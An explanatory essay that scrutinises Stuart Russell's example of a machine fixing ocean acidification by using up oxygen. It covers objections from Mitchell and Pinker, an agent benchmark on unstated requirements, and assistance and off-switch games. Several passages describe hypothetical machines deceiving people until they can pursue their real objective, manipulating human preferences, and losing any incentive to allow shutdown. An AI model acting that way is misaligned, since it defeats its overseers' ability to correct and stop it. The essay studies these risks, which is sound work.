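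The magnesium reaction in those batteries would need far less oxygen. Each molecule of oxygen yields four hydroxide ions, and it takes roughly one hydroxide ion to neutralise one molecule of carbon dioxide. The whole repair would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ moles of oxygen, or 0.01 per cent of the supply. Magnesium would run short long before oxygen did, since the repair would need about 180 billion tonnes of the metal and the world produces roughly a million tonnes a year.

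If the machine found the magnesium and carried on until a quarter of the oxygen was gone, it would do about 2,500 times as much as needed. It would release more than ten times as much alkalinity as the oceans now contain and push the pH far past the old value, so it would fail at its own objective. A narrow focus on pH therefore can't explain the loss of oxygen in Russell's story, because a machine with pH as its only objective would have stopped much sooner.

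### Lewis and Randall's catalyst

There is a reaction between the ocean and the atmosphere that could use up most of the oxygen, and chemists have known about it for a century:

2N₂ + 5O₂ + 2H₂O ⇌ 4H⁺ + 4NO₃⁻

Nitrogen and oxygen from the air can combine with water to make nitric acid. Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall discussed this reaction in their 1923 thermodynamics textbook, which, according to Lombardo, was the first to make free energy central to the subject. Free energy determines which way a reaction can run, and here it favours the acid. Lewis and Randall thought that a catalyst would let all the oxygen and part of the nitrogen in the air turn the oceans into dilute nitric acid. "It is to be hoped that nature will not discover a catalyst", they wrote, in a passage that Krissansen-Totton and colleagues reproduce.

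Krissansen-Totton and colleagues calculated that, at equilibrium, the reaction would have used up most of the oxygen and left the oceans with a pH of 1.7. They add that in practice rocks would neutralise much of the acid.

The reaction is slow because nitrogen molecules are very hard to break apart. The University of Oxford's *The Rates of Chemical Reactions*, an online textbook chapter, explains that people can live in an oxygen atmosphere only because reactions like this one need a large input of energy to get started. Lightning supplies some of that energy. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues estimate that, at the present rate, lightning would take 20 to 200 million years to use up the oxygen. Meanwhile, microbes turn nitrate back into nitrogen.

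Chemists would like a catalyst of this kind, because fertiliser makers need nitric acid. Schütt, Tort and colleagues report in *N2 Oxidation to Nitrate via a Phase Transition-Based Pathway* that earlier attempts to make it from nitrogen with electricity failed, because the nitrogen was too hard to activate and the electricity tended to produce oxygen from water instead. *Electrochemical oxidation of molecular nitrogen to nitric acid* (2021) also discusses this competing reaction. But the difficulty is a weak objection to the ocean example, because the chemist in that story is superintelligent.

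The Oxford chapter contains an even closer parallel to Russell's story, because it also involves an attempt to clean up pollution that accidentally removes the oxygen. It describes the search for a catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides from car exhaust, and warns that if the "perfect catalyst" for smog also sped up nitrogen's other reactions, the air could lose its oxygen to the sea. There is no evidence that Russell knew this passage or the one in Lewis and Randall, and he could easily have thought of a runaway catalyst himself.

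In any case, the reaction would be useless to his machine because it makes acid. If a quarter of the oxygen reacted this way, it would produce about 7 × 10¹⁸ moles of hydrogen ions, more than twice what the oceans' alkalinity could neutralise. If rocks neutralised none of the excess, the oceans' pH would drop to about 2.5, roughly that of vinegar.

### Whether people would suffocate

Breathing depends on the pressure of the oxygen in the air. At sea level this is about 159 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and losing a quarter of it leaves 119. That is the oxygen pressure at about 2,300 metres, near the altitude of Mexico City, where millions of people live. Most people at sea level would survive the change, but many would have headaches and get out of breath for some days, and it would be dangerous for some people with heart or lung disease.

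People die at much lower oxygen levels. Air is normally 21 per cent oxygen. At normal pressure, people may lose consciousness at 6 to 10 per cent, and they die within minutes below about 6 per cent. At sea level, the machine would have to remove more than half of the oxygen before people might lose consciousness, and about 70 per cent to kill them quickly. The pressure of oxygen on the summit of Everest is about a third of its value at sea level, and a few well-acclimatised climbers have reached it without bottled oxygen, though nobody could stay long.

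People who live at very high altitudes would be in danger. The last column below gives the altitude at which today's air would be about as hard to live on, allowing for the moisture the airways add to each breath.

| Place | Altitude | Oxygen pressure now | After losing a quarter | Like living today at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 0 m | 159 mmHg | 119 mmHg | 2,300 m |
| Mexico City | 2,240 m | 121 mmHg | 91 mmHg | 4,400 m |
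| La Paz, Bolivia | 3,640 m | 102 mmHg | 76 mmHg | 5,700 m |
| La Rinconada, Peru | 5,100 m | 84 mmHg | 63 mmHg | 7,000 m |

La Rinconada, a mining town, is the highest permanent settlement in the world. After the loss, La Paz would have less oxygen than La Rinconada has now, and nobody has ever lived permanently in conditions like those in the bottom row. Some of these people would die and the rest would have to move downhill, which they could probably do if the oxygen fell over a year or more.

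Sea life might fare worse than people. The amount of oxygen that dissolves in water depends on the pressure of oxygen in the air above, so surface water would also lose about a quarter of its oxygen. Some deep water already has very little oxygen because rotting plankton uses it up. A machine trying to save the oceans could therefore leave large parts of them unable to support fish.

### What the faults affect

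Russell's argument about things left out of an objective doesn't depend on this reaction, but it does lose an example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires competition for resources, which is mostly missing here because healthy seawater hardly competes with breathable air. An oceanographer who noticed this might reasonably wonder how carefully the rest of the case had been checked.

The example can't be defended by supposing that a superintelligent machine would know chemistry that people don't. The machine might well discover new catalysts, but it couldn't change how many oxygen molecules the air contains or how many hydrogen ions it has to neutralise. Even if some unknown process did waste oxygen on the scale Russell describes, most of the people who suffocate in his example would still be able to breathe.

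A sounder version of the story could use olivine, which usually contains a little nickel, a metal that is poisonous to sea life in large enough amounts. To deal with all the carbon dioxide that the oceans have absorbed from human activity, a machine would need about 500 billion tonnes of olivine, more than 60 million times what Vesta spread. If the rock were 0.2 per cent nickel, the machine would put about a billion tonnes of nickel into the sea, and it would have no reason to look for a cleaner rock if its objective covered only pH.

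## The objection that so capable a machine would know better

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, answered Russell's article in the same newspaper within weeks. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), she quotes his sentence about the climate control system and objects to the kind of machine it describes. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which she also quotes, requires a machine to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Such a machine should realise that people who ask for less carbon dioxide also want to survive. Mitchell concludes that Russell has imagined a machine that is far wiser than any human but still lacks common sense.

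### Whether common sense comes with intelligence

Mitchell thinks Russell and Bostrom assume that a machine could have a person's flexible intelligence and a computer's speed and precision, without human slowness, emotions, biases or need for sleep. She doubts that intelligence can be separated so easily from the rest of a person, because she sees emotions, desires and a sense of self as being as much a part of human intelligence as reasoning is. She therefore thinks nobody could simply "insert" an objective into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop together with its other abilities as it lived among people, and its common sense and values would restrain how it pursued them.

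She also suggests that some apparent human failings may make general intelligence possible. She cites Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast and answers "perhaps not". Your neurons do complicated calculations all the time, but you can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have just as little access to its own circuits. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine that can't add fast could presumably use a calculator, as people do.

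Mitchell admits that she can't prove any of this. Her main evidence is that intelligence, emotions and values occur together in people, but even people sometimes have one without the others. A good confidence trickster has excellent social judgment and uses it to work out what his victims want so that he can rob them. Mitchell could fairly reply that the trickster still wants ordinary things, such as money and comfort. Hardly anyone grows up willing to sacrifice the human race to lower carbon dioxide levels, although the anti-natalists in Russell's book come close.

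In December 2022, Mitchell developed the argument in a column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She accepts that computers often misinterpret what people want. For example, one programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a learning program that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards. But Mitchell disagrees with people who expect the same fault in a machine that surpasses humans at every mental task. She writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that such a machine would have no goals or values until somebody gave it some.

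In 2019, Mitchell thought that researchers should be trying to understand intelligence itself, and that without more insight into it, speculation about superintelligent machines was no basis for policy. In the later column, she also mentions the more immediate risks of job loss, bias, privacy violations and misinformation, and says there is little overlap between the people who worry about these and those who worry about alignment. But she still mainly asks for a broad scientific theory of intelligence, and writes that until there is one, "we cannot even define the problem".

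Such a theory would be welcome, but companies don't need one to build the machines, just as engineers built steam engines for a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics. Mitchell's doubt that engineers can insert goals is also less comforting than she suggests. If they can't, they can't insert good goals either, and people would have to hope that the machine's upbringing gave it good ones.

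### Pinker's dam

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had already made a similar objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), an essay for a collection inspired by Wiener's work. In one of the stories he objects to, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, as in Hawking's anthill example but with people in place of the ants. In another, a machine turns the reachable universe into paper clips. A third machine, told to maximise human happiness, puts everyone on a dopamine drip or rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. If it learned what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces, it might instead cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

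Pinker calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to transmute elements and rewire brains would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build an intelligent machine and forget to include them.

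The charge of misunderstanding fits some of Pinker's examples better than others. The machine that makes smiley faces has misunderstood what happiness is. But the machine at the dam may have understood everything, including what a flood would do to the town, and opened the gates because its instructions covered only the water level. The ocean and climate examples are like the dam, since the machine in them understands what pH and carbon dioxide are.

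Pinker also weakens his own case when he separates intelligence from goals. He argues that clever robots needn't want to enslave anybody, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". But if intelligence doesn't make a machine want power, it is hard to see why it should make one want to do what people intended.

Pinker's point about human stupidity is stronger. Engineers usually develop a technology in stages and test it before they use it, and Pinker says that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks. The ocean example requires somebody to release a new catalyst into the whole sea without a proper trial. In *Human Compatible*, Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail. He compares telling those people to be quiet because the culture will fix the problem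 to telling witnesses to a hit-and-run not to call an ambulance because somebody will call one.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

Russell's book came out before Mitchell's article, so its sixth chapter answers the objection as Pinker and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had put it. Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set it would understand the problems it was causing them. Russell accepts that the machine may well understand. But if the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something they value, so the machine can know about the problems and still have no reason to avoid them.

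Knowing that people would object to a plan isn't enough to stop a machine from choosing it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a climate machine has two plans. The first replaces the world's power stations and cleans the air in 80 years. The second also removes the people, and takes 60. The machine correctly predicts that 10 per cent of people would object to the first plan and 100 per cent to the second. If its objective is to finish as soon as possible, it chooses the second. It would make the same choice if it had no idea what people thought, because their objections don't affect how it ranks the plans.

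The choice changes only if the engineers include people's objections in the objective. If each percentage point of people who object counts as one extra year, the first plan scores 80 + 10 = 90 and the second scores 60 + 100 = 160. Lower is better, so the machine now chooses the first plan and replaces the power stations. These scores depend on what people think, so Mitchell and Pinker are right that social understanding matters. Good behaviour requires it, but somebody still has to give the machine an objective that uses it.

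Without such a reason, better social understanding could make matters worse. The climate machine would know that people would try to stop the second plan if they heard about it. Russell writes that the best behaviour for a machine with the wrong objective might include deceiving people into thinking they had given it a reasonable one, until it had enough time to achieve its real one. A machine with the general wisdom and social skills Bostrom describes would be much better at such deception than one that knew only about the atmosphere.

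This reply rests on what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by seventeen. He also uses David Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to happen from facts about what does happen. You could study a chessboard and its pieces forever without learning that the goal is checkmate, because people can play other games with the same board and pieces.

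Russell does think that Brooks and Pinker have noticed something useful. He agrees that a machine would seem stupid if it changed the colour of the sky while pursuing some other goal and ignored people's displeasure. He thinks it would seem stupid to us because we generally care what other people want and know that we don't know all of it. His own remedy starts with a proposal to build both characteristics into machines.

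Russell's reply works much better against Pinker, who also separates intelligence from goals, than against Mitchell. She thinks a generally intelligent machine could never end up knowing what people value and being indifferent to it. Russell points out that existing learning algorithms accept any reward signal, so engineers who use them take the orthogonality thesis for granted. Mitchell could answer that in 2019 those algorithms had produced only narrow systems, such as programs that play chess or Go, and that we can learn little from them about a machine with general intelligence.

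### Pinker and Russell in 2020

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (June 2020), Pinker said that even stupid artefacts have more than one goal. A car is designed to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He agreed that a powerful optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, but thought it would also be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean always behaving as we wish, which left nothing to argue about.

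Russell also said that the number of goals made no difference. A machine with several goals still has to decide which of two futures is better, so its goals amount to a single ranking of futures. He thought that if you included a thousand things in the ranking, you would probably leave out a million more. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky among important human values, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but a lot of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

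Pinker replied that the scare stories all involve a single goal, and that engineers would test a system thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell doubted that testing would be enough, because Intel had run billions of test calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed a fault that caused some arithmetic errors. He thought, as he had written in his book, that nobody could simulate everything a superintelligent machine might do.

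Pinker then used this difficulty to argue against Russell. People are unpredictable, and nobody can learn about the physical world faster than experiments allow. This makes it hard to foresee everything a machine might do, but also hard for the machine to become superintelligent and for its plans to work. This is a good argument against the ocean example, in which a planet-sized reaction has to work the first time. If the machine first tested the catalyst in a sealed tank, its owners could also see the oxygen fall.

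Russell used his examples to discourage people from thinking that some simple objective would solve the problem, not as forecasts. He told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because there would probably be early warnings.

He then offered a real example, which he credited to the inventor Danny Hillis, who treats the fossil fuel industry as if it were an AI system. The industry maximises something like a stream of quarterly profits and ignores the harm it does to everyone else, although people warned of the danger a century ago. Pinker thought the explanation was simpler. People like energy, and fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it. Both explanations may be partly true. In either case, people with as much common sense as Mitchell could require understood the harm and went on causing it, because their jobs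 or their comfort depended on fossil fuels.

Mitchell, Pinker and Russell disagree about different steps in the story. Mitchell rejects the first step, in which somebody gives a general intelligence a goal that has nothing to do with its other values. Pinker accepts that intelligence and goals are separate, but doesn't believe that engineers would build a machine that pursues a crude goal regardless of everything else and then give it so much power. Russell rejects Brooks and Pinker's inference that a machine that understands people's wishes will act on them.

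### What language models do with unstated limits

In 2019, nobody had a good way to test whether a general-purpose machine would notice what people leave unsaid. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, have since made such tests possible. If you ask one how to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, it will write about power stations and forests, and it can explain what is wrong with removing the population. Pinker was right to expect that a machine that could use language well would pick up much of what speakers take for granted.

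But talking sensibly about a task is easier than carrying it out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), of the data company Labelbox, tested 16 language models as agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. The researchers wrote 205 scenarios with the help of AI, set on a simulated iPhone. Each begins with a simple request that leaves something important out. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't expect to lose active projects or files that have no backup.

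The agent could inspect the phone and take up to 50 steps, but it couldn't ask the user any questions. One language model simulated the phone, and another checked the result against a list of requirements that the agent never saw. To pass a scenario, the agent had to meet every requirement.

In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones so they can each listen to a podcast with one ear. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter print the record of an agent that connected the earphones and checked the sound settings. It found that the sound was skewed to the right and the left and right channels were separate. It combined the channels so that each person would hear everything, centred the balance, and restarted the podcast. The user had mentioned none of these settings. An agent that took the request literally would have stopped after connecting the earphones.

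Many attempts went less well. The last column of the results below covers the 56 scenarios in which a mistake could cause severe and irreversible damage.

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of requirements met | Passed where damage could be irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
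| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% | 5.4% |

Even the best model failed more than half of the scenarios, but this rate doesn't show how often it ignores what people leave unsaid in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter looked for hard cases. They had an AI planner revise each scenario until a strong model failed it or the planner ran out of attempts. They then kept only the scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. The models also weren't allowed to ask questions, which a sensible assistant would often do first.

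The differences between related models count against the idea that this kind of understanding simply comes with intelligence. GPT-5 passed more than twice as many scenarios as its successor, GPT-5.1. Extra thinking time raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about one and a half percentage points each, and it didn't help the other models. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that what developers emphasise in training may matter more than general capability. That is plausible, but their planner made the scenarios harder by testing them on particular models, including some from the GPT-5 series, which may have affected the ranking.

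To find out what had gone wrong, they studied 156 attempts in which an agent met only some of the requirements, focusing on cases where it could have found the missing information. Some agents acted on what they could see at the start, without checking things such as the user's calendar. Others switched on a feature but not the settings it needed, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

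Most of these agents could probably explain, if asked, why it is wise to check someone's calendar before silencing their phone, but they did not reliably check it. This gap between understanding and acting is milder than the one Russell describes, in which the machine knows about the harm and goes ahead because avoiding it wouldn't improve its score. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's pass rates can't show whether an agent missed a requirement or noticed it and ignored it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the agent what the user wanted, then see whether it did something else when that earned a higher score.

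A machine in charge of the oceans could do serious damage just by overlooking something. It might know that people need oxygen, and have an objective that fully values their lives, but never measure oxygen levels because the request was about pH.

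## Russell's lectures and interviews since 2021 and the remedy they add

The machine in the ocean example goes ahead without checking whether people mind losing a quarter of their oxygen. Russell's remedy is a machine that would check, because it is designed to treat its instructions as possibly incomplete. He proposed it in *Human Compatible* and has since explained it to general audiences in radio lectures, interviews and an animated film.

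### The Reith Lectures

Russell gave the 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual series of talks on BBC radio, and was the first computer scientist to do so, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The first lecture was general, and the later ones covered weapons, work and how people can keep control of machines, as the New Statesman (2021) reported. He recorded the lecture on control in Newcastle, and the BBC scheduled it for 22 December, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021).

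Russell warned that people who give a superintelligent machine the wrong objective create a conflict they are bound to lose, because the machine "stops at nothing" to achieve that objective. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) quotes this warning and the three principles he would use instead. Under these principles, a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

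In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), an interview published the following June, Russell defines "preferences" as a person's ranking of all possible futures, covering everything that matters to them. Nobody could write down such a ranking, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. Russell says he can't tell whether he would like a future in which he ate durian every day, because some people love the fruit, others find it disgusting, and he doesn't know which group he belongs to.

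An engineer who followed these principles would fix the ocean machine by having it treat the request as evidence of what people want, rather than by adding oxygen to its objective. People who ask for help with acidification very probably want healthier oceans, but that is no reason to think they want nothing else.

According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, Russell mentioned in his first lecture the idea that corporations are profit-maximising algorithms and called it silly to blame them, since "we're the ones who wrote the rules". This fits his earlier complaint that AI researchers blame the objective when a machine does something terrible, because in both cases he holds the people who set the objective responsible. His view somewhat understates corporations' responsibility, though, because they also lobby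 over what the rules will be.

### An interview and an animated film

Before retelling the ocean example in the World Economic Forum interview, Russell gives the example of asking somebody to fetch you a cup of coffee. You don't mean that fetching it should be their life's mission, or that they should kill everybody else in Starbucks to get it before closing time. You expect them to consider all the other things you both care about. He says the usual way of building AI doesn't allow for this, because the algorithms require people to specify everything in the objective.

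He then imagines asking such a system to fix ocean acidification. He says a catalytic reaction could do it "extremely efficiently" but would consume a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people would die over several hours. The figure of several hours is new; in the book he says only that people asphyxiate slowly. He was right to qualify it with "apparently", because most people would survive the loss.

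In the Starbucks example, the machine kills customers because they stand between it and the coffee, so the harm is a means to its goal, while the deaths in the ocean example are a side effect. Russell treats these two kinds of harm as one, as he did with the cancer and ocean stories in his book. The distinction matters less here because he then proposes the same remedy for both.

Russell first considers the obvious repair, specifying the objective more carefully. If you remember to protect the oxygen, a side effect of the reaction poisons all the fish. If you rule that out, the seaweed dies, and so "on and on and on". Each new rule protects only what it names, as with the self-driving car in his book.

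In December 2022, the education channel TED-Ed released *How will AI change the world?*, a six-minute animated film made from the interview. The TED Tech podcast version credits Christoph Sarow as director and George Zaidan and Russell as narrators. Zaidan introduces the subject and Russell does most of the talking. The ocean passage, including the fish and the seaweed, is almost word for word the same as in the interview.

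The film also has two everyday examples that are missing from the Forum's printed transcript but appear in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*. In one, you ask somebody to get you a coffee in an expensive Paris hotel, where it costs 13 euros. They might reasonably come back and ask whether you still want it or whether they should try next door. In the other, somebody about to repaint your house asks whether they can take off the drainpipes and put them back afterwards. Russell says people can ask such questions because they often know that they don't know everything other people care about.

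These examples illustrate the remedy better than the ocean example does, because everyone has had to answer similar questions. They also show that sensible people don't ask about everything, since the painter who asks about the drainpipes doesn't ask whether he may open the paint.

Russell says in the film that AI systems don't have this ability, because people build them in a way that requires them to know the full objective. The film came out six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the claim now looks outdated because chatbots quite often ask users what they meant. They may do so only because they learned from text in which people ask such questions. If so, they may not ask when it matters most.

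The film leaves out the off switch, which Russell discusses in the interview straight after the question about oxygen. He says that a machine unsure of what people want will want to be switched off if they would prefer that, because it is trying to avoid upsetting them even when it doesn't know what it has done wrong. The omission matters because a machine can ask permission only for side effects it has noticed. If the ocean machine never measured the oxygen, it would not know to ask about it, and somebody would have to stop it.

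In an interview that autumn for the article *AI and uncertainty*, Russell said his approach centers on removing the false assumption that the machine is pursuing "a fixed objective that is perfectly known". He recalled that the idea began when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience. That purpose is so broad that a machine would have to keep learning what it involves.

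Language models soon gave interviewers a more immediate topic. In Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI*, Russell thinks the new tools have given people a sense of what it would be like to have general-purpose AI available around the clock, though he doesn't describe them as necessarily a significant threat. He told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether these systems had internal goals. He thought they would naturally end up with goals similar to people's, because they learn by imitating what people write, and people write with purposes in mind.

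In the ocean example, people choose the objective and leave something out, but nobody chooses a *learned goal*, which is whatever a trained system in fact pursues. If a system learned to pursue influence by imitating people who wanted it, its makers couldn't fix that by stating the objective more carefully. Nor could they simply tell the system to be unsure of its goal, because they wouldn't know what the goal was or how to change it.

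### Asking before using up the oxygen

In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) gives a more technical account of the remedy, which he calls an *assistance game*. The simplest version has two players, a person and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise the person's reward, a number that measures how good the result is for her, but only she knows how the reward depends on what happens. The robot starts with a range of possibilities for how it depends on what happens and assigns a probability to each. It revises these probabilities as it sees what she does, including what she asks for and forbids.

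In inverse reinforcement learning, which predates assistance games, a machine works out what a person wants by watching her. In an assistance game, the machine's presence also affects what the person does. She may deliberately teach it, and it can allow for this when it interprets her behaviour.

Suppose that the ocean machine has found Russell's catalyst and knows how much oxygen the reaction will use, but isn't sure whether people mind. It gives a probability of 0.9 to people accepting the loss, in which case the plan is worth +10 to them. It gives a probability of 0.1 to the loss being a disaster, worth −1,000. (The numbers are made up, and a machine that believed this would understand people very badly.) If it goes ahead, the average result is

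0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −91

If it does nothing, the result is 0. It can also ask, at a cost of 0.1 for the delay and the trouble. If people say yes, it goes ahead and gains 10, and if they say no, it does nothing. The average result of asking is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 = 8.9

So the machine asks, and it behaves well despite being wrong about what people probably want, because it has allowed for that possibility.

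The choice depends on the probability p that the machine assigns to a disaster. Going ahead is worth 10 − 1,010p and asking is worth 9.9 − 10p.

| Probability that people would mind | Go ahead | Do nothing | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | Go ahead |
| 0.5% | 4.95 | 0 | 9.85 | Ask |
| 10% | −91 | 0 | 8.9 | Ask |
| 99.5% | −994.95 | 0 | −0.05 | Do nothing |

At 0.5 per cent, going ahead would do more good than harm on average, but the machine still does better by asking. It stops asking only when p falls below 1 in 10,000, because the expected harm that asking prevents is then smaller than the inconvenience of asking. The painter decides what to ask about in roughly the same way. You might well mind about the drainpipes, but you almost certainly wouldn't mind him opening the paint.

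Russell's climate example belongs in the bottom row. Any machine that knew much about people would be almost certain that they didn't want it to reduce the human population to zero, so it would drop the plan without asking. A machine with a fixed carbon dioxide objective could be just as certain and still go ahead with it.

Russell points out in the essay that a machine that can't learn anything more about its objective can always replace its uncertainty with a single average objective. Here the average is −91, so a machine that couldn't ask would leave the oceans alone. But people can tell the machine what they want, so it makes no sense to settle for the average. In this example, asking is worth 8.9 more than doing nothing.

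### Allowing people to switch it off

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell applied similar reasoning to shutting down a machine. Their robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Let U be the plan's value to her, which is negative if the plan would do more harm than good. If she knows U and acts rationally, she will switch the robot off whenever U is below zero. From the robot's point of view, the choices are worth:

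- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]
- the better of acting and switching itself off: max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because the person can block each bad case individually, while the robot has to accept or reject all the cases together. In the ocean example, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 if the wait itself loses no value, and the better of the other two choices is worth 0.

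Russell describes this result as a "nonnegative incentive" for the robot to let people switch it off. That incentive can be zero, as it is when the robot is certain. If it is sure that U is 10, waiting and acting are both worth 10, and the slightest disadvantage to waiting is enough to make it act. So a machine certain that people approve has no reason to ask them or to leave their off switch alone.

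In the same essay, he compares the problem to old genie stories, in which people always use the third wish to undo the first two. An off switch is less powerful than that third wish, since it can't remove the catalyst already in the sea.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

A machine may start with the wrong assumptions about what people could want. Suppose its designers gave it a long list of possible human preferences, but oxygen made no difference in any of them. The machine would then assign zero probability to people minding the loss of oxygen. No evidence could change this, because learning by the rules of probability means multiplying the old estimate by a number that depends on the new evidence, and zero would stay zero. If people protested, the machine would have to conclude that they were upset about something else.

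So the designers could still leave out oxygen, this time from the list of things people might want. Russell acknowledges that the guarantees need assumptions. A robot in an assistance game will be of some use to people, or at least do no harm on average, only if the probabilities it starts with meet certain conditions. Roughly, one condition is that they don't rule out what people really want.

Russell argues that a machine can avoid the oxygen problem without having oxygen on a list of things people care about. Using up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen is a change to the world, as he says in the World Economic Forum interview, and a machine that doesn't know whether people would like that change has a reason to ask. He cites research in which a robot avoids altering things whose value it doesn't know, and so helps people in a "minimally invasive" way.

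This is a good answer if the machine can tell which changes are worth asking about. Any plan to treat the oceans would change a great many things, including currents, plankton, fishing and the price of limestone. In the toy case, each question reduces the benefit by 0.1, so 90 questions would use up a plan's expected benefit of 9. The machine would have to guess which 90 changes mattered most, and to do that it would already need to know a good deal about people.

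The machine would have to learn what people want from their behaviour, which is an unreliable guide. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a mistake and loses. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might infer that she wanted to lose. Similarly, a machine asked to fix ocean acidification could infer from two centuries of burning coal that people want acidic seas. Russell says the machine has to take account of how people actually think, including their limited ability to work out the consequences of their actions. He lists this among the open research problems. He also counts artefacts and social structures as evidence, which helps. A machine could learn a lot about the value of oxygen from pressurised airline cabins and the oxygen cylinders beside hospital beds.

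People can also give the wrong answer when the machine asks. Few of them know what it would be like to lose a quarter of the oxygen, and somebody worried about coral might say yes. If people would wrongly approve a disastrous plan in a fraction e of cases, the value of asking falls from 8.9 to 8.9 − 100e. Asking is then worse than leaving the oceans alone if e is more than about 9 per cent, and it is worth −41.1 if e is a half. A machine that took every answer to be well informed would go ahead whenever people said yes, without allowing for the chance that they were wrong.

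A defender of assistance games can reply that the machine has good reason to explain the plan properly, because its score depends on what people really prefer and it gains nothing from a mistaken yes. This is an advantage over a machine that only needs someone to press "approve". But once a machine allows for people's mistakes, it may also decide that they are wrong to refuse. In the second row of the table, where it puts the chance of disaster at 0.5 per cent, it would go ahead without asking if it believed that people turn down about half of all good plans. The result in *The Off-Switch Game* depends on the person being rational, and a very capable machine could have good evidence that people often aren't.

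The machine might also change what people prefer. Russell says in the interview that one way to satisfy people's preferences is to change them until they are already satisfied. A machine told to fix ocean acidification could persuade everybody that air with less oxygen is good for them. Nobody can simply forbid a machine to influence preferences, because, he says, even reading the *Financial Times* changes them. He thinks moral philosophers will have to help work out which changes are acceptable, and admits that there isn't yet a good answer. This is the weakest part of the proposal, since a machine that talks to people to learn what they want has many opportunities to influence what they want.

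Another objection is that the machine will stop asking people what they want once it is confident, because the more it learns, the less it needs their answers. Nobody wants a machine that keeps asking about obvious preferences, and stopping does no harm if its confidence is justified, but it is dangerous if the machine is confident and wrong.

Whether the machine is certain or only very confident matters a great deal here. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, so it goes ahead without asking, and then sees people running for the off switch. Assume that people do this in 95 per cent of disasters and, by mistake, in 5 per cent of harmless cases. Seeing them run raises the machine's estimate 19-fold, to about 1 in 5,000, which is above the 1 in 10,000 at which asking becomes worthwhile, so it stops and asks. If it had started with a probability of exactly zero, it would have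 carried on.

Even the merely confident machine has a reason to stay on until it gets its answer, because asking is worth about 9.9 to it and being switched off is worth nothing. Designers can make it more cautious by reducing the penalty for asking or raising the penalty for a disaster. If they set the disaster penalty at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the machine asks unless the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10 million. Russell's durian example suggests another reply. People don't fully know their own preferences and keep changing them, so a sensible machine should never become completely certain.

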